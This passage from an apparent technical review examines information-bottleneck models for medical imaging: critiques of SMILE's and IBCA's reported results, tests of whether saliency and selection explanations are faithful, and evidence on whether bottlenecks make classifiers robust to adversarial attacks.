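Some of the reported gains are overstated. The abstract reports that, on retinal images, the model beats the second-best model by 7.72 points in overall recall and 6.35 in mean recall. This comparison leaves out Q2L, a competing model whose scores in the paper's own results reduce the gains to 0.70 and 5.42 points. Another competing model, TS-Former, is listed with the same five scores on both datasets, which is almost certainly a copying error.

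In the reviews MICCAI published of Cui and colleagues' paper, two of the three reviewers recommended acceptance and one gave a weak reject. The critical reviewer found the notation confusing, could not see how the network implemented the causal correction, and thought the novelty was mostly in combining existing techniques. Cui and colleagues replied that the correction consists of sampling the attention heads with equal weights, and that the mixture of Gaussians makes their method more than a simple combination. Another reviewer pointed out that one Gaussian per disease might not handle several separate lesions, such as polyps in different parts of the colon. Cui and colleagues did not address this in their published reply. No reviewer questioned the recall figures or the strength of the basic version.

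The evidence for interpretability is a few attention maps in which IBCA covers the marked lesions more fully than competing methods do. Cui and colleagues did not measure this overlap across the test set.

### SMILE, for several sources of data

*SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that combines several sources of data and uses only selected parts of each. These parts might be genes, blood tests, patches of a scan or connections between brain regions. Each source m has an explainer, a small network that scores every element of the patient's data xᵐ. A mask is set to 1 for the k highest-scoring elements and 0 for the rest. Multiplying xᵐ by the mask gives the selected data x̃ᵐ, which an encoder turns into a code. A classifier makes the diagnosis from the codes of all the sources.

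The budget k limits how many elements the network selects. For the breast cancer data, which are the same molecular measurements that Dong used, k is 30 from each source, or 90 out of 2,503 in total. Yang and colleagues say they chose k by experiment, as the smallest value before performance dropped. During training, a Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the strict selection, as in VIBI.

On top of the budget, SMILE penalises information:

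−log q(y|z̃) + β Σₘ I_α(Z̃ᵐ;Zᵐ).

Here z̃ joins the codes of the selected data from all sources, Zᵐ is the code of the complete data from source m, Z̃ᵐ is the code of the selected data from that source, and I_α is the matrix-based Rényi quantity that Yu and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues use an example with four features to show why a budget alone isn't enough. Two pairs of features separate the classes equally well, so a budget of two features doesn't determine which pair to select. The penalty favours the pair whose values are more tightly clustered, because its entropy is lower.

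The penalty is meant to limit I(X̃ᵐ;Xᵐ), the information that the selected data contain about the complete data. SMILE instead measures the information between their codes, and the two are equal only if the encoder loses nothing. SMILE's encoders must lose information, since the one for CT scans reduces 4.9 million pixel values to 1,024 numbers. By the data processing inequality, the information between the codes is at most the information between the data, so the penalty can fall because the encoder discards detail, even if the mask selects just as much. Yang and colleagues call the assumption of a lossless encoder over-optimistic and leave its removal to future work. Their generalisation bound, which extends Kawaguchi and colleagues' result, also omits the term for what a trained encoder memorises.

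### Results on five datasets

Yang and colleagues tested SMILE on the following tasks. Kappa measures agreement with the true grade beyond what chance would produce.

| Task | Patients | Sources | Measure | SMILE | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtype | 875 | Three kinds of molecular data | Accuracy | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 351 | Three kinds of molecular data | Accuracy | 85.1% | 84.9% |
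| COVID-19 severity | 751 | CT scan, 81 clinical features | Accuracy | 92.4% | 83.3% |
| Glaucoma grade | 100 | Retinal photograph, cross-sectional eye scan | Kappa | 72.4 | 70.1 |
| Depression | About 1,600 | Structural and functional brain scans | Accuracy | 67.4% | 63.6% |

SMILE's leads on the two molecular datasets are negligible. On breast cancer, an earlier published result for the runner-up was 87.7%, which would put it ahead of SMILE. On Alzheimer's disease, the runner-up has a higher AUC than SMILE, at 91.6% against 90.3%. This runner-up is DMIB, which Fang, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Dynamic Multimodal Information Bottleneck for Multimodality Classification*. SMILE does show that predictions from 90 measurements can match those of models that use all 2,503. This would not let a hospital run a cheaper test, because the 90 differ from patient to patient and the explainer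 needs the full set to choose them.

SMILE's COVID-19 result is the most impressive and the hardest to explain. SMILE reached 92.4% accuracy with both CT scans and clinical features, but only 66.8% without the scans and 68.9% without the clinical features. HUST-19, a model released with the dataset, scored 83.3%. DMIB scored 73.2%, while predicting mild illness for everyone would give 73.1%. Fang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from combining the two sources on the same task, with accuracy of 68% for CT alone, 69% for clinical data alone and 73% for both.

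Differences in testing may explain part of the gain. Fang and colleagues held out a fifth of the patients. Yang and colleagues describe their result in one place as a cross-validation average, but elsewhere they describe choosing the best of five models for a final test. Running every model on the same split would show how much of the gain is real.

On the depression data, two other bottleneck models had higher AUCs than SMILE.

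| Model | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEIB | 52.2% | 82.2% | 68.5% |
| MIB | 55.9% | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| SMILE | 67.4% | 73.5% | 69.7% |
| MoNIG | 63.6% | 67.9% | 64.8% |

Yang and colleagues argue that the higher AUCs don't translate into usable decisions. MEIB's accuracy and F1 are about what a model would get by calling everyone depressed, since 52% of the participants were depressed. But its higher AUC means it ranked patients above healthy people more reliably than SMILE did, so the cut-off between the two diagnoses was probably poorly chosen. If the scores in each group followed normal curves of equal width, a well-chosen cut-off would give an accuracy of about 74% at MEIB's AUC of 82.2%. Setting the cut-off on validation data is routine, and without it the comparison is unfair to MEIB and MIB.

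### Testing SMILE's explanations

Yang and colleagues compared SMILE's image explanations with those of two post hoc methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the network's responses. SHAP estimates each feature's contribution by averaging the effect of adding it to different combinations of the others. The comparison used fidelity and sensitivity, and lower is better for both. Fidelity here is the average drop in the predicted class's probability when the network receives only the regions marked as important. Sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation after a small change to the input.

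| Test | LIME | SHAP | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence drop, COVID-19 | 36.4% | 48.1% | 30.2% |
| Confidence drop, glaucoma | 12.0% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| Sensitivity, COVID-19 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Sensitivity, glaucoma | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

LIME and SHAP explained a different model, which had the same encoders but no explainer. That model was trained only on complete images, so an image with most patches missing would be unlike its training data and could lower its confidence even if the explanation were perfect. SMILE was trained on masked images, so part of its advantage probably comes from how the predictors were trained. Applying LIME and SHAP to SMILE itself would have been a fairer test.

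SMILE's own confidence drop of 30.2% is also puzzling. Its classifier is supposed to receive only the selected patches, so removing the others should change almost nothing. The softened mask may let other patches through, as happened with VIBI, or the explainer may select different patches when given the reduced image. In either case, the drop undermines the claim that the diagnosis used exactly the displayed patches.

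A separate test replaced the learned masks with random ones. The scores below are for random masks on all sources, with standard deviations over ten runs.

| Task | Random masks | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtype | 70.7 ± 8.3 | 87.3 ± 0.2 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 67.1 ± 9.7 | 85.1 ± 1.1 |
| COVID-19 severity | 80.3 ± 7.2 | 92.4 ± 0.5 |
| Glaucoma grade (kappa) | 67.1 ± 6.2 | 72.4 ± 0.5 |
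| Depression | 63.9 ± 0.9 | 67.4 ± 2.3 |

Learned selection beat random masks on every task, and its results were far more stable on all but the depression data. This is the best evidence that SMILE's explainers find something useful. The gap is largest for molecular data, where a random choice of 30 genes will usually miss the informative ones. The gap is only 3.5 points for depression, where random masks did slightly better than the strongest rival, MoNIG. On the COVID-19 data, random masks beat DMIB by 7 points, so something other than the explanations must account for much of SMILE's lead over that model.

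It is harder to judge whether the selected features make medical sense. For the molecular data, Yang and colleagues list the five highest-ranked features from each source and cite studies linking most of them to the disease. Some links are loose. For breast cancer, the study cited for the gene TEX10 is about colorectal cancer, and the one for the microRNA miR-520b is about head and neck cancer. The paper describes the five microRNAs selected for Alzheimer's disease as "associated with breast cancer", apparently by mistake, because most of the studies cited there concern Alzheimer's disease. Cancer researchers have studied so many genes that a random selection would also produce matches, and Yang and colleagues did not count how many it would produce.

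The COVID-19 maps mark patches with known signs of the disease, such as hazy areas in the lung, but the only evidence for this is selected examples. For depression, the maps for patients and for healthy people overlap substantially, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the maps don't show what distinguishes the two groups. The model could still be using real differences, because it may use the same regions in everyone and base its diagnosis on the values there. A psychiatrist couldn't see those values on the map. The regions also varied between training runs, though six of the ten runs converged on the same area at the back of the brain.

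### Whether the ablations isolate compression

None of these three papers reports training its final network with β = 0 and everything else unchanged. Li and colleagues come closest. On the lymph node slides, they varied β, the weight on the information penalty, from 0.001 to 100, and the AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.865, within the variation between runs. They did this only for the first stage, before the encoder is tuned, so the results don't show whether β affects the patches chosen for tuning or the final accuracy.

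Cui and colleagues fix β at 0.001 and remove the whole bottleneck in their basic version. That version therefore lacks both the random sampling and the KL penalty, and either could account for the small gains.

Yang and colleagues prove that SMILE's objective for a single source reduces at β = 0 to that of INVASE, an established feature-selection method, but they don't report a run at that setting. That comparison would have been informative. Their random-mask test keeps the penalty and changes the selection, so it measures the value of the explainer.

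The information penalty may have been too weak to matter on the COVID-19 and glaucoma datasets, where Yang and colleagues trained on batches of eight patients. If they estimated the Rényi quantity within each batch, it could not exceed log₂ 8, or 3 bits per source. With their values of β, compression could then change the loss by at most 0.045 for COVID-19 and 0.006 for glaucoma. Lowering the predicted probability of the correct diagnosis from 1 to 0.956 also changes the loss by 0.045. The budget k, which removes most of the input, probably shapes SMILE's explanations on those tasks far more than the penalty does.

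## Testing whether the explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, but this can't be checked directly because nobody has a record of what the model used. Schulz and colleagues note that a map highlighting an area that looks irrelevant may be correct, because the network may depend on that area. Researchers therefore rely on four indirect checks. Each can expose an unfaithful map, but a good result always has other possible causes. Three need only the model and some images, so it makes sense to run them before the fourth, which takes an expert's time.

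### Deleting and keeping the marked regions

The first check is to remove what the map marks as important and see whether the prediction changes. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, ran it on chest X-rays in two directions:

- For deletion, they removed the highest-scored pixels first and recorded the model's output as they went. With a good map the output falls quickly, so the area under the curve is small.
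- For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the X-ray and restored the original pixels in the same order. With a good map the output rises quickly, so the area is large.

Insertion and deletion tests catch different errors. In the earlier example of a mammogram with two malignant masses, a map might mark only one, because either is enough for the diagnosis. Restoring that mass brings the diagnosis back, so the map does well on insertion. The map does badly on deletion because the diagnosis stays the same when the marked mass is deleted and the other remains.

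*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this problem with a toy network. Two units each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Explanations that cite the first unit, the second unit or both all reproduce the output perfectly, and choosing the shortest still leaves two candidates. To show that both units affect the output, one has to switch on each unit by hand while the input is off.

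Neither direction shows why the output changed. A network trained only on complete scans may lose confidence because of the holes rather than the missing tissue. SMILE's comparison with LIME and SHAP had the same weakness.

### Randomising the weights

A saliency map that explains what a network learned should change when the trained weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomizing the whole network at once, progressively more layers, and single layers. They also compare the maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

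According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM scored well on other measures but do not depend on the model's weights or training data. Their maps can therefore look convincing on every scan without revealing anything about the network.

The weight-randomisation check needs adapting for a model with a built-in selector, such as SMILE. The selector computes its mask from the input alone, so randomising the classifier's weights does not change the mask. Retraining the whole system on shuffled labels is more informative.

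"The Dead Salmons" takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions. The paper proposes a formal test to prevent the same mistake with networks. Researchers apply their explanation method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, score every result in the same way, and compute

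p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

Twenty copies are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations. Probes at every layer of the language model BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative much better than chance, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, because much of the information was already in the representations of individual words and remained after passing through random layers. A probe that predicts edge irregularity from a breast network's code therefore wouldn't prove that the network had learned to measure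 it.

A map that passes the test depends on the learned weights, which the paper calls a low bar, but that dependence may have little to do with the diagnosis.

### Perturbing the input slightly

For the third check, researchers add a little noise to a scan or shift it by a pixel, confirm that the prediction stays the same, and compute the map again to see whether it changes. Repeating this many times gives a sensitivity score like SMILE's. Explanation methods that inject random noise also need a second run on the unaltered scan, because their maps can vary from one run to the next.

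"The Dead Salmons" cites studies in which small changes to the input radically changed the explanation. In one, researchers designed changes that kept the prediction the same but made the explanation map look almost any way they chose. A radiologist given very different maps for two scans that look identical wouldn't know which map to believe.

A stable map isn't necessarily faithful, though. A map that marked the centre of every scan would get a perfect score for stability. And if the network switches to different evidence after the alteration, a faithful map will change too.

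### Comparing the map with an expert's outline

The last check measures how well the marked region overlaps with an expert's outline of the tumour, usually by intersection over union (IoU). A poor match can mean that the map is wrong or that the network based its prediction on something other than the tumour. Either could explain the results in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, where a radiologist rated 150 maps from a conventional 3D network without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

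A good match between a map and a tumour is also ambiguous, because tumours are often conspicuous and a method that marks any conspicuous spot will overlap with them. Even a map that correctly identifies the region the network used doesn't show which property of that region it used.

A match between the map and the tumour outline is even weaker evidence of faithfulness when the network was trained on outlines. The segmentation loss forces the shared layers to represent where the tumour is, so a map computed from those layers may highlight the tumour even if the classifier relies on the surrounding tissue. If training also pushes the map towards the outlines, their overlap mostly measures how well that training worked. This applies to MIB-Net's contribution map, because the network learns to segment and its two tasks guide each other.

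Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, used expert-drawn masks during training to steer networks towards the right features. This improved accuracy on test data that differed from the training data, but the improvement did not correspond strongly to how far the saliency maps had moved towards the features the experts had marked. A more direct test for a network that classifies breast scans would be to keep the tumour and replace the surrounding tissue with tissue from another patient. If many diagnoses changed, a map confined to the tumour would be leaving out tissue that affected the network's output, although the diagnoses might also change because the edited scans were unlike those used in training.

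### Masks that encode the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated a failure specific to explanations that select part of the input in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. It arises when a selector, which chooses the pixels to keep, is trained together with the predictor that receives them.

Suppose half the scans in a set show benign tumours and half show malignant ones, and the bottom-left and bottom-right pixels are black in every scan. The selector receives the whole scan and keeps only the bottom-left pixel if the tumour is benign, or only the bottom-right pixel if it is malignant. The predictor receives only the pixel that was kept. Its value is useless because it is always black, but its position gives the diagnosis, so the predictor is right every time.

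Training favours a mask that encodes the diagnosis in a single pixel. If each kept pixel adds 0.01 to the loss, this mask adds 0.01, while one that keeps 300 pixels of the tumour's edge adds 3. The information bottleneck doesn't rule out the single-pixel mask either, because the mask carries exactly 1 bit about the scan, and that bit is the diagnosis, which makes it a minimal sufficient code.

Jethani and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The best jointly trained solution keeps at most one pixel if the image determines the label, the penalty rises with the number of pixels kept, and there are no more classes than pixels.

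An overlap test can miss a selector that encodes the diagnosis in its mask. The selector could keep all 400 pixels of an outlined tumour and add one background pixel for malignant cases, which would still give those masks an IoU of 400/401, or about 0.998. Training a new predictor on the masked images, a common way to avoid unfamiliar inputs, doesn't reveal the code either, because the new predictor can learn it. Masks containing the code would also outperform random masks, so SMILE's success in that comparison doesn't rule it out.

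The remedy is an evaluator trained without the selector's masks. EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced, trains on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being kept. The positions of the kept pixels then carry no information about the label, so the evaluator has to use their values. Given one black corner pixel, it should assign each diagnosis a probability of 0.5, and its accuracy would be 50%. A second method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way and then trains the selector to choose pixels that this predictor can use.

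On handwritten digits, the results were as follows. BASE-X is a control that trains the selector and predictor jointly but otherwise copies REAL-X's optimisation.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% by keeping a single pixel per image. SMILE is closely related to INVASE, so its explanations particularly need this check.

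The team also used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%, which is close to guessing. REAL-X did better under EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether each method's selection gave enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank at 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

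Joint training can also produce explanations that omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal level might make heart imaging the best guide to a patient's risk, while a normal one might make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can read the troponin level, keep only the relevant scan, and leave troponin out of the explanation. On three synthetic datasets with such a feature, REAL-X selected it every time, while the joint methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

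EVAL-X has limits. It is trained on images in which each pixel has an even chance of being kept. For a digit with 784 pixels, this keeps about 392 and almost never fewer than 340, so a mask that keeps 20 is unlike its training data too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) also shows how to evade it. One method encodes a model's prediction about a film review by selecting words according to how strongly they are associated with each label. With ten words per review, EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7%, high enough to pass the threshold below which encoding is flagged. With longer selections it reached 92.5%, the same as the model's accuracy on full reviews. A similar method for scans would display a typically malignant-looking patch whenever the network predicts cancer, whatever the prediction was based on.

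### Bottleneck maps on chest scans

Khakzar and colleagues tested Schulz and colleagues' noise-based method on two chest X-ray datasets and added two variants. The inverse variant looks for the smallest set of features whose removal destroys the prediction, so it should mark both masses in the mammogram example. The multi-layer variant computes maps at three depths and keeps only the areas that all three mark.

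The first dataset has expert-drawn boxes around signs of eight diseases. The second, BrixIA, has a COVID-19 severity score from 0 to 3 for each of six lung regions. For the first dataset, the table gives the average IoU between the explanations and the boxes. For BrixIA, it gives the average IoU between the explanations and the regions scored 3, using a network trained to detect those regions.

| Method | Eight diseases | Severe COVID-19 regions |
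|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.077 | 0.011 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Plain gradients | 0.114 | 0.052 |
| Original bottleneck map | 0.114 | 0.222 |
| Inverse variant | 0.088 | 0.243 |
| Multi-layer variant | 0.189 | 0.257 |

The multi-layer variant did best on both, but an IoU of 0.189 is still low. Two regions of equal size with that IoU share less than a third of their area. The original method only tied with plain gradients on the eight diseases.

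A closer match to the experts' boxes also didn't always mean a more faithful map. The inverse variant matched the boxes less well than the original on the first dataset, but deleting the areas it marked changed the network's output more. One X-ray suggests why boxes can be a poor standard. The expert had drawn a box around an enlarged heart, while the multi-layer map marked only the corners of that area. The diagnosis depends on the heart's width, so the network could well have used the heart's edges.

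In another comparison, two networks had similar AUCs of 0.790 and 0.788, but their inverse maps had average IoUs of 0.024 and 0.065. The second network's training had put more weight on the rarer positive labels, so the maps may have revealed a difference in what the networks learned that the AUCs did not show. Another network was trained only on the total severity score for each BrixIA image, but its map values still had a correlation of up to 0.48 with the severity of individual regions, compared with almost zero for random maps.

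In *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on lung CT scans from Moscow, using a set of 1,110 scans, 856 of which showed COVID-19, and holding out 30% for testing. Four physicians then compared bottleneck maps with Grad-CAM maps on 30 scans chosen to represent every level of severity. They preferred the bottleneck maps in most cases and rated most of the bottleneck maps as locating the disease satisfactorily.

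This shows that the maps are good at finding lesions, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. The classifier was right on only 73.9% of test scans, and calling every scan positive would have been right on about 77%. The physicians judged whether a map matched the disease, not whether it matched the classifier's reasons. Demir and colleagues also removed everything outside the lungs from both kinds of map, so neither could have revealed a shortcut elsewhere in the scan. They acknowledge that the bottleneck maps tend to underestimate the affected area, which they attribute to the pressure to minimise information.

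### Information leaking through named concepts

Extra information can also hide in a concept bottleneck model, where one network scores named concepts and a second predicts the diagnosis from the scores. Suppose the first network gives these scores for an irregular edge:

| Tumour | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth edge | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Irregular edge | 0.7 | 0.9 |

A threshold of 0.5 classifies every edge correctly. But the four scores also reveal the diagnosis, so the second network can get the diagnosis directly from them instead of inferring it from the edge.

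Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this leakage for each concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ;Y) − I(c;Y)] / H(Y)),

where c is the true concept and ĉ the network's score. In the earlier example where irregularity matches malignancy 90% of the time, the true concept holds 0.53 bits about the diagnosis. A score that reveals the diagnosis holds 1 bit, so the leakage is 0.47.

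Measuring ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, and both identified every concept and label correctly. When the team replaced the predicted scores with the true concepts, one model lost no accuracy, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of what the true concepts allowed. On images of skin lesions with 18 named features, the correlation between the leakage measure and this shortfall was 0.49. In seven other test settings, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.84.

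This is dangerous in medicine because a clinician may correct a concept without knowing what else its score contains. In one of the paper's examples, a model uses concepts such as tumour grade to recommend cancer treatment from a biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover, so the model may learn to include clues about spread in the grade's score. Correcting the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to tumour grade.

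An incomplete set of concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 model types that Parisini and colleagues compared. Giving concept accuracy more weight in the loss reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it. Passing only a yes or no for each concept does prevent leakage if the two networks train separately, but the diagnosis then has to rely on the concepts alone. With some of the skin concepts removed, diagnoses based on the true values of the rest were only 84% accurate, down from 99.9%. An information bottleneck on the concept layer can also leave some leakage, because leaked information can improve the diagnosis enough to outweigh its penalty.

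*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes the aim of removing all leakage. It argues that the evidence linking leakage to poorer interpretability is often inconclusive, and that real concept sets are usually incomplete. When they are incomplete, a model often needs some leakage to be accurate and still respond properly when someone corrects a concept. Parisini and colleagues instead conclude that if no further concepts are available, the task isn't suited to a concept-based model. The disagreement is partly about goals, since a model can respond well to corrections even if its concepts don't show all the reasons for its predictions.

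### Whether explanations help clinicians

Only experiments with clinicians can show whether explanations improve decisions, because a physician can find a faithful explanation useless or be persuaded by an unfaithful one. These experiments should compare the decisions clinicians make when they see an AI's prediction with an explanation to those they make when they see the same prediction without one.

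Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, report one of the best results in favour of explanations. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles, first with an AI's predictions and later with explanations as well. The explanations named a visual characteristic and marked where it appeared. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), which is less than half an extra image diagnosed correctly per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

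All participants saw the explanations second, on images they had already diagnosed, so practice or memory could account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because studies in radiology suggest that physicians rarely remember individual images. Their classifier also learned its explanations from dermatologists' annotations, which probably made the explanations easier to use. Because of that training, their resemblance to expert reasoning is weak evidence that they are faithful, as with tumour outlines.

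Other experiments found no benefit. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies, of which they rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Three of those eight count against explanations:

- Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans each. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and an added attribution map raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.
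- Forty-five emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps during real clinical work and did not change their diagnoses.
- Twenty-eight clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. More detail made the explanations harder to understand, had no effect on trust and made the diagnoses worse.

The review counts 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions directly as positive. That probably overstates the value of explanations, because the positive results include the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, nearly all of which came from the predictions.

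Explanations may do most harm when the AI is wrong. Only six studies in the review tested this explicitly. In one, clinicians agreed with the AI in 86% of the cases that the researchers had chosen because its answer was wrong. In another, explanations made clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. The two studies with positive results used designs meant to discourage automatic agreement, such as showing contrasting explanations. None of the 33 explanation methods reviewed is an information bottleneck, so the review's findings apply to bottleneck maps only by analogy with other attribution maps.

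## Testing whether compression makes the classifier more robust

Papers on bottleneck training often claim that it makes networks more robust. This can mean that a network resists deliberate attacks, handles noisy or useless inputs, or works at a hospital that supplied no training data. A network can do well at one of these and badly at the others, so each needs its own test.

### Deliberate attacks

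An ordinary network responds to thousands of fine details in an image. An attacker can shift many of them slightly towards the wrong label, and the combined effect changes the prediction even though a person sees no difference. A bottleneck that discards most of these details gives the attacker fewer to exploit, and the noise in the code may hide the effect of the rest.

Compression doesn't guarantee robustness, because I(X;Z) is an average over natural images, whereas an attacker looks for the most damaging change to one image. A one-bit code, "benign" or "malignant", can still flip when a few pixels change if the scan lies close to the boundary between the two. The penalty limits how many bits the code holds, but it doesn't control how much an image must change to flip them.

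Early results were encouraging. Alemi and colleagues attacked networks that read handwritten digits. A simple one-step attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to between 1% and 5%, and dropout raised this only to between 5% and 16%. VIB networks did better, and their advantage grew with β. A more thorough attack reduced the accuracy of the ordinary and dropout networks to 0%, while VIB networks kept substantial accuracy over a broad range of β.

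The team altered 30 photographs to try to make networks label them "soccer ball". The attack always succeeded against ordinary networks but failed on 13 of the 30 images (43%) against the VIB network. It also needed changes nearly seven times as large against VIB as against the same design without a bottleneck. However, the VIB network still mislabeled all 30 images, so the 13 failed attacks had only failed to produce the label "soccer ball".

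On digits, VIB networks were surprisingly robust even with β close to zero, which suggests that compression was not the only cause. Alemi and colleagues attribute this robustness to the mathematical form of the noisy encoder and its decoder, which together behave roughly like a quadratic classifier instead of a linear one. Comparing VIB with an ordinary network therefore overstates the effect of the penalty.

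In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi made the stronger claim that CEB can outperform adversarial training, the standard defence, in which a network trains on attacked images. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, the CEB networks classified 93.9% to 95.1% correctly, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained network. Many CEB networks also did better under the type of attack used in adversarial training, although they had never trained on attacked images. Under another type of attack, the best CEB networks classified more than 80% of images correctly, compared with 45.7% for the adversarially trained network.

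Some of these results should have raised suspicion, because a network with no defence scored 66% under that second attack, which suggests that the attack was weak. The results also depended on removing the network's normalisation layers. CEB networks that kept them rarely exceeded 10% under the attack used for adversarial training.

### Gradients that mislead the attack

Most attacks calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's loss. If the loss is flat or jagged around an image, this calculation gives no useful direction, and the attack can fail even though a damaging change exists nearby. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation, and it makes a network look robust when a more thorough search would find the damaging change.

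Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, found signs of gradient obfuscation in both VIB and CEB networks. On digits, VIB again did well against the one-step attack, even when the attack could shift each pixel by half the full brightness range. Shifts that large can turn every image into the same grey square, so no network should score better than the 10% expected from guessing. Some VIB networks did, so the attack must have missed changes that would have fooled them. A stronger attack, restarted from many random points, reduced accuracy to zero even with smaller shifts.

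On CIFAR-10, some undefended networks beat the 45.8% accuracy reported for adversarial training when the attack started from only one point. A combination of stronger attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for the undefended networks and 15.8% for the best CEB network. CEB results varied widely between random starts, and Korshunova and colleagues couldn't identify why. They call their experiments inconclusive about whether networks with bottlenecks are any more robust than undefended ones, but conclude that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence.

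They also built a simple problem in which the ideal code is robust. One feature ranges from −10 to 10, and its sign always matches the label. Another ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign matches 90% of the time. The ideal one-bit code records only the sign of the wide-ranging feature, and changing that sign usually takes a large shift. The trained VIB network also used the other feature, so an attacker could exploit it by shifting that feature by 1. The problem lay in the training or the approximate loss, since the robust code was optimal under the objective.

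The advantage that Qian and colleagues reported for their multitask bottleneck also came from a one-step attack, so the same doubt applies.

### Where the evidence stands in 2026

Overestimates of this kind are common. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They found lower robustness than previously measured in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

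Researchers now often combine bottlenecks with adversarial training. *IB-RAR* (2023) adds a bottleneck penalty to several training methods and reports better robustness whether or not training includes attacked images. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which a small network trains on attacked images and learns to copy the outputs and internal features of a larger, adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, their reproduction of the original method scored 83.3% on unaltered images and 51.8% under AutoAttack.

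This is far above 15.8%, but it is weak evidence about compression, because the loss contains no estimate of I(X;Z) and replaces the compression term with a term for copying another network's features. Takahashi and colleagues cite research in which robustness comes from adversarial training and copying only transfers it. Their two new variants improved accuracy on unaltered images by about 0.8 points and left the AutoAttack result almost unchanged.

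Outside medicine, *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) tests a bottleneck of discrete codes as a defence for networks that classify radio signals. One version seems to reduce the effect of attacks, but according to the paper, measuring how far attacks shift the codes may require more than its 1,000 samples per class.

A smaller code is not automatically safer, and reducing its size can even create weaknesses. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that represent more features than their code has units. The features must then share units, so a small change to one also affects others. In simple networks, attacks found by search closely matched those predicted from this overlap, with an average cosine similarity of at least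 0.92. This finding concerns the number of units, not the number of bits, and a VIB code with 256 units can have a low I(X;Z) without forcing features to share units.

The bottleneck's position may also matter. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (2024) argues that an early bottleneck should protect a network much less than one near the output, because fewer layers come before it to separate useful information from the rest. If the segmentation branch of a multitask network splits off before the bottleneck, any protection for the diagnosis would not extend to the outline.

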